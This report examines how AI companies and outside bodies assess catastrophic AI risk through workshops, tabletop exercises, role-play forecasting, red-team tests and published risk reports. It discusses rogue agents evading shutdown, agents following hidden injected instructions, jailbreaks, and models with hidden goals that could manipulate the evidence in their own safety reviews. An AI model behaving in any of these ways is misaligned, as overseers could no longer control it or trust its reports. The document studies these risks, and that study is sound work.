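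The public record doesn't settle whether the three researchers or OpenAI are right about the dismissals. Even if it did, that wouldn't show whether OpenAI's staff suffer from groupthink, which concerns how a group reaches decisions. The researchers also feared that communications about their dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, because colleagues who don't know exactly what the three did can't tell which conversations are safe to have. Anonymous surveys from before and after the dismissals would be better evidence of this effect than either side's statements.

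Other staff have also made alarming statements in public. After researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, said AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan also mentions a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for tools to slow automated AI development.

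These statements show that some employees can express great concern and keep their jobs, at least for a time. They don't show how representative those employees are, whether their numbers are right, or how they arrived at them. Coxon criticized Anthropic by saying that its staff understand the danger well but feel "locked in a race to get there first". If Coxon is right, better discussion might improve the company's estimates without changing what it does.

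If Marks is right about seniority, differences in rank could also make a group more alarmed. A junior engineer who thinks the agent's risk is 1% may not want to say so to a team leader who has publicly warned of extinction. At a company whose executives are confident that the risk is low, the engineer with the 20% estimate would have the same problem. The facilitator therefore shouldn't assume that anyone who stays silent is more worried than the rest of the group.

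It would help to ask each employee privately for their own estimate of the risk and their guess at the group's median estimate. If the median is 10% but almost everyone guesses 3%, employees are more worried than their colleagues realise, and have probably been taking each other's silence for confidence. If the estimates are low and the guesses high, people may be exaggerating their concern in public.

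Anonymity is weak in a group of only eight people, since everyone may recognise the phrase "untested backups" as the database engineer's. A coordinator from outside the team's chain of command could collect the answers, rewrite the reasons in neutral words and combine them with another team's. The coordinator should also ask whether anyone has a concern that secrecy rules prevent them from raising in the room, and say who is cleared to hear it.

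## Acting out a crisis in a tabletop exercise

So far the eight employees have listed disasters, estimated their probabilities and argued about them. In a tabletop exercise they would have to respond to one. They might find out who can switch the agent off at two in the morning, and whether that person would dare to do it. But they couldn't learn how likely the agent is to go wrong, because the designer of the exercise has already decided that it does.

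### How an exercise runs

The designer first chooses the roles. At the AI company, six of the eight employees could play an on-call engineer, a database engineer, the head of product, a lawyer, a press officer and the computer manager of a hospital that uses the agent. The seventh could act as referee and the eighth could take notes. The choice of roles affects the result. For example, if nobody plays the database engineer, the group may never ask about the backups.

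The players then receive the starting facts. It is 2 a.m. on a Saturday, and the agent began deleting the hospital's patient records 20 minutes ago. If the designer had written "two minutes", the same team might have saved nearly all the records.

Organisers introduce new events, called injects, at set times. After a quarter of an hour the hospital says it is turning ambulances away, and later a reporter calls. Injects keep the players under pressure, but they also push the story in the direction the designer wants. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of AI exercises at the research organisation RAND in which the second turn usually makes the crisis worse. Players may come away thinking that AI crises generally get worse.

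The players respond by proposing any move they like or by choosing from prepared options. Prepared options save time, but a team that can choose only between shutting the agent down and leaving it on may not think of cutting off its access to one database.

Then the referee rules on what each move achieves. Suppose the team orders a shutdown. One referee might rule that the agent stops within five minutes and the hospital loses 200 records. Another might rule that the agent had already passed its task to a second agent, which keeps deleting records. The same decision would leave the team reassured after the first ruling and frightened after the second.

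Afterwards the group reviews what happened. A facilitator who asks "What did you wish you had?" will get a list of things to buy or build. Asking which safeguards would have prevented the crisis may produce a calmer discussion.

The limits of the exercise are easy to see if we split the risk in two:

P(serious harm) = P(crisis begins) × P(response fails, if it begins)

The employees earlier estimated a 4% chance that the destructive error would begin (0.10 × 0.40) and a 25% chance that the backups would then fail to prevent serious harm, or 1% for the whole path. Suppose the exercise reveals that only one person knows how to restore the backups, and that this person doesn't answer the phone at weekends. The employees might reasonably raise the 25% to 50%, which raises the whole path to 2%. If the company then trains a second person, they can lower both figures again. But they have learned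 nothing about the 4%, because the designer assumed that the error had begun. They should estimate that chance before the exercise, since treating a disaster as a fact tends to make it seem more likely.

The referee's rulings aren't evidence about the second part either, because a ruling that the backups fail is the referee's opinion. The exercise does reveal some facts about the company, such as the unanswered phone.

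### Forecasting decisions by role-play

The best case for role-play as a forecasting method comes from the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong. They took real conflicts, disguised most of them, and compared ways of predicting what the parties had decided.

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes how students role-played a nurses' pay dispute. Each student read a single role and then an account of the conflict. They negotiated in groups of five, with two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. Groups that had no agreement after 30 minutes had to accept the mediator's help. Most groups took between 45 minutes and an hour. Each group then marked which decision on a list came closest to its own, and that choice counted as its forecast. Other students read the same material and picked the decision they thought most likely, without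 role-playing.

Green later added three conflicts and dropped one that had involved no interaction between the parties. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, gives the share of correct forecasts for the resulting eight:

| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided judgment | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest over state support | 17% | 5% | 29% |
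| American footballers' pay | 25% | 13% | 60% |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 75% |
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 29% | 40% |
| Investment in steel plants | 33% | 35% | 59% |
| One employee's pay grade | 25% | 35% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 64% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 62% |

Role-play did better than unaided judgment in every conflict. Game theorists, who study strategic decisions, averaged 31%, the same as students using unaided judgment. In Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, other experts who relied on their own judgment did little better than novices, and those with more experience did no better than those with less.

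Acting out a conflict led to more accurate predictions than thinking about each party's role in the nine conflicts covered by *Role thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011). Groups of novices who acted out the conflicts predicted the decisions correctly 60% of the time. Students who only thought about the roles were right 33% of the time, and naval postgraduates, whom the researchers counted as experts, were right 31% of the time. Guessing would have been right 28% of the time.

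So the interaction seems to explain most of the role-players' advantage. A negotiator's second offer depends on the reply to the first, and few people can follow several rounds of this in their heads. The conflict that Green dropped fits this explanation. It concerned a drug company's board deciding what to do about one of its products, with nobody present to speak for consumers or regulators. There the game theorists were right 84% of the time and the role-players 76%. Leaving this conflict out is reasonable if the aim is to study interaction, but doing so makes the game theorists look worse.

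### Objections to the experiments

Eight or nine conflicts is a small sample, and the researchers chose them. Critics of the first study suggested that game theorists might do better on other kinds of dispute, so Green picked the three new conflicts to match types that game theorists had tried to predict. The game theorists' accuracy rose to 39%, but role-play reached 63% on the same three. This answers part of the objection, but Green admits that nobody can show the conflicts are representative, and that choosing well-documented ones may have excluded the kind that game theory works best on.

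The lists of possible decisions are a bigger worry for anyone who wants to use the method. For six of the eight conflicts, Green or Armstrong drew up the list after the conflict had ended, so they could make sure it included something close to the real outcome. A company facing a live crisis can't be sure its list will. Hindsight may also have affected which details went into the descriptions. But all the forecasters had the same lists and much the same descriptions, so hindsight can't easily explain why role-players did so much better.

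In 2005 the only comparisons of this kind that Green knew of were Green's own and Armstrong's. Both researchers favour the method, so a replication by a sceptic would be more useful than testing a tenth conflict.

Stories of ignored role-plays need the same caution, because people remember the role-plays that were right and have little reason to mention the ones that were wrong. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, recounts how high-ranking American officers acted out the bombing of North Vietnam and found that limited bombing would fail. The president chose limited bombing anyway, and it failed. In New Zealand, executives at an electricity company role-played their competitors in a new market, disbelieved the result and, according to one of their managers, later suffered for it.

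AI disasters differ from these conflicts in a more basic way. Green's role-players predicted which of a few options people would choose in a dispute that everyone already knew about. Some questions an AI company faces are similar, such as whether the head of product would agree to switch off the agent on the busiest day of the year, or whether the company would pay a thief who had stolen customer data. A role-play might predict these decisions better than the head of product could by introspection.

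Acting out a crisis is much less helpful for predicting what the AI agent will do. A student can play a union negotiator fairly well because they know what it is like to want more money. Nobody knows what it is like to be an AI agent that has gone wrong, so whoever plays it will give it human motives, or motives from films. Some failures, such as an agent deleting a database by mistake, also involve no negotiation to act out.

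### Four AI exercises

Intelligence Rising is a game about a race to build very powerful AI. Players act as the American and Chinese governments and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. They decide what to research, what to regulate and whom to cooperate with, and facilitators rule on the results. In published lessons from 43 games over four years, the facilitators concluded that races are destabilising, that avoiding catastrophe depends heavily on international cooperation, and that corporate and national interests are hard to reconcile.

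These lessons may well be true, and several have support from outside the game. But they come from what facilitators noticed, not from forecasts players made before and after. A game about a race will also tend to produce races. If its designers make safety research slow and penalize rushing only lightly, most games will end badly, however sensible the players are. The more useful findings are probably about the players, such as how readily they abandon an agreement once they suspect a rival of cheating, though even those depend on how much players can gain by cheating under the rules.

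The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, runs a similar exercise in which one player controls the AI. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, spent an afternoon playing a rogue AI and wrote afterwards that the simulation had changed how Adler thought about AI risk. This is interesting because Adler already knew the subject well, but it is one player's account. It doesn't show whether the other players changed their estimates or whether anyone's became more accurate. A safety researcher playing a rogue AI also knows where the defences are weak. If the researcher outwits the other players, they learn about a weakness worth fixing, but not whether a real system would look for it.

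RAND has published much more about its method. Smith and colleagues ran one scenario, Robot Insurgency, four times over two months, beginning in the spring of 2025. Each group had between 11 and 14 members. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former American officials and the rest were analysts. The fourth group consisted entirely of officials, while nine of the third group's 12 members were junior analysts.

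Each session lasted two hours. The players acted as the president's senior national security advisers, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, a cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones and robots and disrupted water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had done it. The agents were spreading around the world and seizing factories, and they did not communicate.

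Notetakers recorded which questions the players argued over and which capabilities and plans they wished they had. The clearest result was that the players' response depended on whom they blamed. Players who suspected China talked about an act of war and preparing for a move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, players wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, so they asked for faster ways to trace an attack. They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be infected.

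This is a good finding about how officials might reason, but it follows partly from the exercise's design. The designers hid the culprit in the first turn and offered suspects who called for opposite responses, so players were bound to want to know who did it. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they chose to emphasise loss of control and made small changes between sessions to sharpen the discussion. Those changes make it harder to tell whether two groups differed because of their members or because of the script.

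Smith and colleagues report no probability estimates from before or after the sessions. They weren't trying to find out how likely such an attack is. A reader who concludes that RAND found a robot insurgency likely has misread the exercise.

RAND has since used the format for another scenario, Two Moonshots, in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). It also held sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials who played cabinet members, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). These sessions aimed to help officials engage practically with AI risks, which again is different from estimating them.

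The fourth exercise took place on 8 April 2025 at a symposium in Washington. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), participants played American agencies, including the CIA and the State Department, and foreign powers such as China. They had ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI company might have lost control of a system. They then received signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese breakthrough. They had to judge which reports to believe and to agree on a response.

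The organisers' account doesn't include the number of participants, any scores, or any estimates from before or after the exercise. The organisers conclude that present methods of crisis response "may not be equipped for the speed and ambiguity of AI-driven threats". One attendee said there was no plan or manual for any of it. That is probably correct and worth knowing, but one could also find it out by asking the agencies whether they have plans or manuals. The players also began the day with the institute's own research on AI risks, so if someone had collected estimates at the end and found them higher, the increase could have come from the reading, the arguments or the drama.

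### Knowing whom to call

Emergency planners hold such exercises mainly to prepare staff and help them get to know their counterparts, neither of which requires judging whether a crisis will happen. For example, someone who has met the head of the local hospital will probably reach that person faster in an epidemic.

The review by Chambers and colleagues found that the evidence for even these benefits comes largely from what participants and organisers said afterwards. People can truthfully report that they now know the procedure, but they are less reliable judges of whether they will follow it in a real crisis.

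AI companies seem to benefit in the same way. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* describes a four-hour exercise that the US government's cybersecurity agency held at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. More than 50 AI experts from government and from companies such as Amazon Web Services and Palantir took part. The organisers kept the details of the simulated attack secret. An agency official said the exercise had helped the government and the companies work out whom to contact in each other's organisations. Another participant said it had helped identify possible new threats. The agency planned to use the lessons in a written guide to AI security incidents.

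Even a list of phone numbers can be more useful than a better estimate of a crisis's probability. Suppose the AI company normally takes three hours to find somebody allowed to switch off the agent, and the exercise cuts this to 20 minutes. The agent then has much less time to do damage, whether the chance of a crisis is 4% or 9%. A month after the exercise, the company can check the improvement by phoning the on-call engineer one night without warning, which is much easier than checking a new probability estimate.

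Better coordination should, if anything, lower employees' estimate of the risk of serious harm, because they have become better at stopping it. If the estimate rises after a session that went smoothly and revealed no new weakness, the facilitator should ask why, since the players may have just found the story frightening. A team that struggled has better reason to raise its estimate, provided the difficulty came from a real problem, such as a missing permission, rather than a harsh referee.

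Players may also learn the wrong lesson about procedure. A two-hour game starts with the right people already awake and in the room, so it doesn't test whether the company could reach them in a real crisis, which may be the first step to go wrong.

### One striking game

Suppose the AI company's exercise ends with the agent evading the shutdown and the hospital closing. How much should this change the employees' estimate of how likely the real agent is to cause serious harm?

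Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds:

odds after the game = odds before the game × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the game's result if the real agent were going to cause serious harm, divided by its probability if the agent weren't. If the designer wrote the disaster into the script, the result was equally probable either way, so the ratio is 1 and an estimate of 4% should stay at 4%. If the designer and referee know something about the agent's real weaknesses, the ratio might be a little higher. A ratio of 1.2 would raise the estimate to about 4.8%. Raising it to 9% would take a ratio of about 2.4, and it's hard to see how a role-play could justify that unless it revealed a fact the employees could check outside the game.

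Even in Green's experiments, which are the most favourable case, single role-plays were often wrong. On average, 38% gave the wrong decision, and for the telephone takeover 60% did. The most common result across all the runs of a conflict was right for seven of the eight conflicts. This is a strong argument for repeating an exercise, but repetition helps only when individual runs are more accurate than guesses. If a game's assumptions are wrong, repeating it makes people more confident in the wrong answer.

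The 43 games of Intelligence Rising therefore provide less evidence than 43 independent tests would. Because the games share rules, they can also share errors, just as the eight employees can when they all read the same test report. If the errors of any two games have a correlation of 0.5, 43 games carry about as much information as two independent ones. If the correlation is 0.1, they carry about as much as eight. Nobody knows the real correlation, but changing the rules and referees between games is the obvious way to lower it.

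Repeating an exercise with different players still helps to find things that one group would miss. Only one of RAND's four groups pointed out that a rogue AI spreading through the world's networks would probably have compromised the telephones too, so nobody could trust the calls needed to organise a response. An organiser who ran just one of those sessions would have had a three-in-four chance of missing this.

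RAND plans to rerun the scenario with different assumptions. Some groups might be able to trace the attack quickly, and others might start with better-protected infrastructure. If the groups that can trace the attack still can't agree on a response, tracing mattered less than the first players believed.

An AI company with enough staff could do something similar with 12 teams. Half the teams would play with working backups and half with broken ones, and each half would be split between two referees. If teams limit the damage in five of the six games with working backups but only one of the six without, the result depends on the backups, so the company should test its real ones. If the results differ by referee instead, the referees disagree about how the agent behaves, and the company should ask them why before it believes either.

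The full version is expensive because it needs 12 separate teams, since people who have played once know what is coming. A cheaper version records one team's moves and sends them to several referees, who rule on them without seeing each other's answers. This works for only one turn at a time, because the team's next move depends on the ruling, but comparing the rulings shows within a day how much of the story came from the referee. The referees should include both people who work on the agent and people who have tried to break it.

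None of this shows whether the company's games are realistic, because every team could share the same mistaken belief about AI agents. To find out, the company would have to act out incidents that have already happened, as Green did. The facilitator would disguise the names, exclude anyone who recognised the case, and compare the players' decisions with the real company's. Suitable cases are hard to find, because few companies publish what their managers said to each other during an incident, and most staff at an AI company will recognise any incident that is documented well enough to use.

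## How AI companies run red-team tests and risk workshops

In a tabletop exercise, a referee decides whether the agent falls for a trick. In a red-team test, people try the trick on the real agent and record what happens, for example that it obeyed 12 of 200 hidden instructions. Risk workshops collect people's judgments, such as the eight employees' estimates of 4% or 9%. A company needs both red-team tests and workshops, because a test can't measure how many criminals will attack next year, and nobody in a workshop can know how the agent reacts to a trick until someone tries it.

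### From a test result to an estimate

A threat model shows which part of a risk estimate a red-team test can inform. On the employees' path to data theft, a red team that sends the agent hidden instructions learns only about the second step, where the agent has an estimated 20% chance of following them.

Even for that step, the result isn't the number the employees need. If the agent obeys 12 of 200 instructions, it fails 6% of the time per attempt, while the employees' 20% covers everything a thief might try in six months. For a thief who makes n independent attempts, each with a chance s of success, the formula is:

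P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 6% chance of success, four attempts give a 22% chance that at least one succeeds, which is close to the employees' figure. Ten attempts give 46%, which would raise the chance of the whole path from 1.5% to 3.5%. The employees have to get the number of attempts from the threat model, in which they ask who wants the data, how long that person would keep trying, and whether anyone would notice the failures.

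A test with no failures can make an agent look safer than it is. Even if the agent obeys none of the 200 instructions, its true failure rate could be as high as about 1.5%. (Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives the approximate upper limit at 95% confidence.) A thief could use a simple program to make 100 attempts, and if each had a 1.5% chance of success, there would be a 78% chance that at least one worked. The 1.5% limit also assumes that the thief's tricks resemble the red team's.

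The threat model also determines which tests the company runs. If employees think only of customers, nobody will test what a contractor could do. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's filters against bioweapons requests were off for contractors for 11 months, during which contractors had 133 million exchanges with its models. A red team that tested the filters only on the public product could have missed this gap.

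It helps to write down what each result would mean before running a test. If the employees agree that a failure rate above 2% would double their estimate for the data-theft path, nobody can easily dismiss a bad result later by calling the attacks unrealistic.

Judgment becomes more important as AI models improve, because once a model passes every test of a dangerous skill, testers have nothing harder to give it. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The company had plenty of test results by then, but people still had to judge what they meant. Anthropic (2026) admitted in its log of policy changes that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

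### Comparing attackers with and without AI

When the danger is misuse, a company also has to know how much its AI model adds to what an attacker could do without it. A red team can get dangerous advice out of a model without showing that the advice is better than what an attacker could find with a search engine. A controlled study can test this by giving the model to only some of the teams.

The best-known early example comes from the research organisation RAND. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest had small teams play malicious groups planning a biological attack. Some teams could use only the internet, while others also had a language model. Experts rated how workable the plans were, and their ratings showed no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without the model.

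The comparison group makes the RAND study far more informative than a collection of alarming chatbot answers. But a small study can easily miss a real difference. With eight teams in each group, the true difference would have to be about 1.4 standard deviations for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is nearly five times the average effect of fear appeals in Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis. The RAND teams also only wrote plans, so the study couldn't show whether a model would help people carry one out.

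RAND's result is also out of date, because the teams used models from 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, includes more worrying later findings from OpenAI. OpenAI judged that before it added safeguards, its research tool, deep research, was "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. Anthropic has since run its own trials comparing novices with and without access to a model. OpenAI's finding is a company's judgment about its own product and doesn't contradict RAND's result for older models, but the RAND study isn't evidence that current models are safe.

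Companies also compare models with different baselines. OpenAI's threshold for helping novices uses the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's threshold for weapons assistance compares the expected harm with that in a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline.

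The choice of baseline can decide whether a test result counts as a danger. If 10% of novices complete a harmless practice task with a search engine, 28% with last year's AI model and 30% with the new one, the new model adds 20 percentage points over the search engine but only two over last year's model. The second comparison helps show whether this release makes things worse. But if companies always compare a new model with the latest rival, the total risk can rise by two points at a time without any single release looking dangerous.

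A company can also evaluate one red team by comparing it with another. Anthropic pays outsiders through a "bug bounty" to find jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. It set a goal of developing an internal method that found jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system, compared it with its bounties from April to September 2026, and declared the goal complete in October.

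Without such a comparison, a count of jailbreaks is hard to interpret, since finding 50 could mean that the red team is good or that the safeguards are bad. Comparing two teams' lists can also give a rough estimate of how many jailbreaks both missed. If one team finds 40 and the other 30, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The teams have found 50 different ones between them, so about ten remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones. The estimate also doesn't measure how likely a real attacker is to find one of the jailbreaks they missed.

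### What four companies disclose

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of how a company turns such evidence into a judgment. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July 2026, it publishes a risk report every three to six months. In each report, it must explain what its threat models are, how it chose them, what the tests found, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains.

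Internal experts do the assessment and write the draft. Other staff then look for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the draft with the feedback and make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Both must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' AI is dangerous anyway.

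The policy also has some protections for dissent. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted final report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. It's harder to guess who raised a concern among that many people than in a room of eight.

The order of the steps is less reassuring, because reviewers who start from a finished draft that calls the risk "very low" could be influenced by that conclusion. Anthropic could ask them to look at the evidence and write down their own estimates before they see the draft's conclusion. It may already do so, but the policy doesn't mention it.

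In a pilot of these reports, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. They called it "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with the names of its four authors, a review by two other employees and an independent review by METR. Named reviewers have some reason to be careful, and readers can compare their views with the authors'. Publishing the reviews separately also preserves disagreements that a single agreed text would leave out.

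Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) goes into much more detail. Its first threat model is misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The argument has eight main claims, with likelihoods given in words in their headings. The third claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that the company doesn't know about. The report supports this with four claims that such misalignment is unlikely or somewhat unlikely, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause trouble, the training of these particular models, and tests of their behaviour.

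The combined weight of four such claims depends on whether they are independent. Suppose someone starts from even odds and takes "unlikely" to mean 20% and "somewhat unlikely" to mean 33%. Each "unlikely" claim then divides the odds by four, and each "somewhat unlikely" claim divides them by two. Two independent claims of each kind would divide the odds by 64, leaving a probability of 1.5%. If all four claims relied on the same observations, the probability might still be near 20%. These percentages are invented, but people can agree with every word and still interpret the headings this differently.

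The August report also claims that "threat modeling is sufficient". This means that nothing important is missing from the list, which even experienced mechanics misjudged in the experiment with diagrams of car faults. The report also includes a review by Anthropic's model Claude. This could be an easy way to get objections, but a review by a model with hidden goals would be poor evidence of whether it had them. Anthropic's policy warns that once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, they may be able to manipulate the evidence.

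OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also start from threat models, but have disclosed less about how people develop them. METR quotes their frameworks as they stood in December 2025. OpenAI keeps a threat model for each of three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It uses each one to identify the AI abilities that would meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models. If an AI model reaches OpenAI's "High" level, the company requires safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, it also requires them during development.

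Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and the minimum abilities a model would need to follow each one, so testers know what to look for. If a path requires three abilities and the model clearly lacks one, it cannot yet follow that path. But analysts may overlook an easier path that requires only the other two, and then mistake the same test result for proof of safety.

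Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and lists scenarios that could lead to each. Its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) describes threat-modelling exercises held internally and, where necessary, with outside experts. Of the disclosed practices, these exercises are the closest to the risk workshop that the eight employees held. A leadership team then decides whether to approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. The framework doesn't specify whether participants put probabilities on the scenarios, or whether they do so before talking to each other.

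Crisis drills are harder to compare. OpenAI took part in the US government's simulated attack at Microsoft's offices, but the organisers kept the details secret. The procedures in Anthropic's policy don't include a drill, and the passages that METR quotes from the other companies' frameworks don't describe any. The companies may well hold drills without announcing them, as many companies do for cyberattacks.

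The table compares the four companies on six questions drawn from research on estimation and group discussion. "Undisclosed" means the policies and assessments discussed here don't describe a practice, though the company may still follow it.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the scenarios? | Internal experts | Authors undisclosed; Safety Advisory Group approves threat models | Undisclosed | Staff, with outside experts where necessary |
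| Who estimates the risk? | Internal experts; chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the assessment is adequate | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Do estimates come before discussion? | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Do outsiders take part? | Yes, in feedback and published reviews | Yes, in testing; role in scenarios undisclosed | Yes, in METR's 2026 assessment; role in scenarios undisclosed | Yes, in threat modelling and METR's 2026 assessment |
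| Does a decision depend on the result? | Yes; chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide | Yes; safeguards required at set levels, but leadership can override the advisory group | Partly; thresholds exist, but who can stop a release is unclear | Yes; development stops at the critical level if safeguards can't reduce the risk |
| What does the company publish? | Policy, redacted risk reports, some outside reviews | Framework and test results; workshop estimates undisclosed | Framework and test results; workshop estimates undisclosed | Framework and scenarios; workshop estimates undisclosed |

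Some entries for the last three companies may be out of date, because they rely partly on frameworks from 2025.

The third row probably shows the most important gap. Companies have good reasons to keep detailed attack scenarios secret, but it wouldn't help a criminal to know whether experts wrote down their estimates before meeting, how many experts took part, how far apart their estimates were, or whether the discussion changed them. If a company published these details, outsiders could at least tell whether a "very low" risk rating came from 12 people who judged the risk separately or from one author whose draft nobody contradicted.

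### Scores and grades from outside

Several groups have tried to assess the companies from their published documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

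Risk modelling is part of the assessment's risk identification section, along with sorting known risks and searching for unknown ones. The median score for that section was 16%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 47%, so companies could close much of the gap by doing what a competitor already does. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unidentified risks. A premortem would address this weakness most directly, since frameworks usually begin with a fixed list of dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

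All 12 companies also scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Even with a perfect estimate of the risk, a company needs such a limit, like the eight employees' threshold of 5%, to decide what to do.

The scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a company could score well by promising workshops it never holds, or badly because it doesn't describe the excellent workshops it runs. Stelling and colleagues did the study at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and based the criteria on a risk-management approach that SaferAI had proposed, so a company with a different but sensible method might lose points. Anthropic's score is for an earlier policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026.

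The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses more kinds of evidence. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered public documents and company survey answers up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in six areas, although not every expert graded every area. These are the grades for the four companies in the two most relevant areas, with the overall grade:

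| Company | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |

The grades for risk assessment cover what companies have done, such as tests for dangerous abilities, trials with human users and testing by outsiders before release. OpenAI came first because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with a variety of external testers. On safety frameworks, the institute found that companies had published fuller documents, but some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. It recommended that OpenAI's leaders give up their power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

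The institute also found that all four companies had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold, so the "yes" entries in the fifth row of the comparison are less reliable than they look.

The panel had no fixed weights, so two experts could grade the same evidence differently because they cared about different things. The experts also had to assume that the companies' official statements were true. Some of the overall grade has little to do with risk assessment. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Reasonable people disagree about that call, and endorsing it wouldn't make a company's estimates more accurate.

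### Reviewers with access to company secrets

An assessor who sees private evidence can check claims that outsiders have to take on trust, but then the company usually has some say over what the assessor publishes. METR's work in 2026 shows how much the terms can vary:

| Assessment | What METR saw | What companies could do |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies, February to March | Internal models with their raw reasoning, and private information about their use and monitoring | Leave without announcement, redact private information |
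| Anthropic's August report, section on misalignment | The internal risk report only | Veto the review or redact it |
| Anthropic's August report, section on automated research | The private risk report and extensive other data | Redact private information, while METR could disclose that it had |

The most ambitious of these is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keep running without human knowledge or permission.

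METR divided the question into means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they would get past the safeguards). This threat model shows which evidence bears on which part of the question. A test in which an agent escapes from a locked-down computer is evidence of means, but it doesn't show that an agent would try to escape without being told to. METR concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be very hard to shut down.

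METR is unusually open about the weaknesses of its process. Any company could have withdrawn without outsiders knowing before it approved the use of its private information, so readers can't rule out that a fifth company joined, disliked METR's findings and left. Companies could also remove details, and METR disclosed a removal only when it considered the details highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it thought were neither solid nor important enough to include, and it acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected these decisions.

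The companies didn't have the right to approve the final report, though. They received a draft one week before publication and could suggest corrections. This is an improvement because correcting facts gives a company much less influence than being able to block a conclusion.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could still have vetoed their review of this section of the August report, or cut any part of the review. The company made no cuts, and their conclusions stayed the same. But they had agreed to the work under older terms and saw only the report itself, so they could judge its argument better than they could check the facts behind it.

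METR had much better access for the section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. People can agree about the size of a risk and still disagree about whether it is time to act, which is another reason to define the threshold precisely before anyone looks at the evidence.

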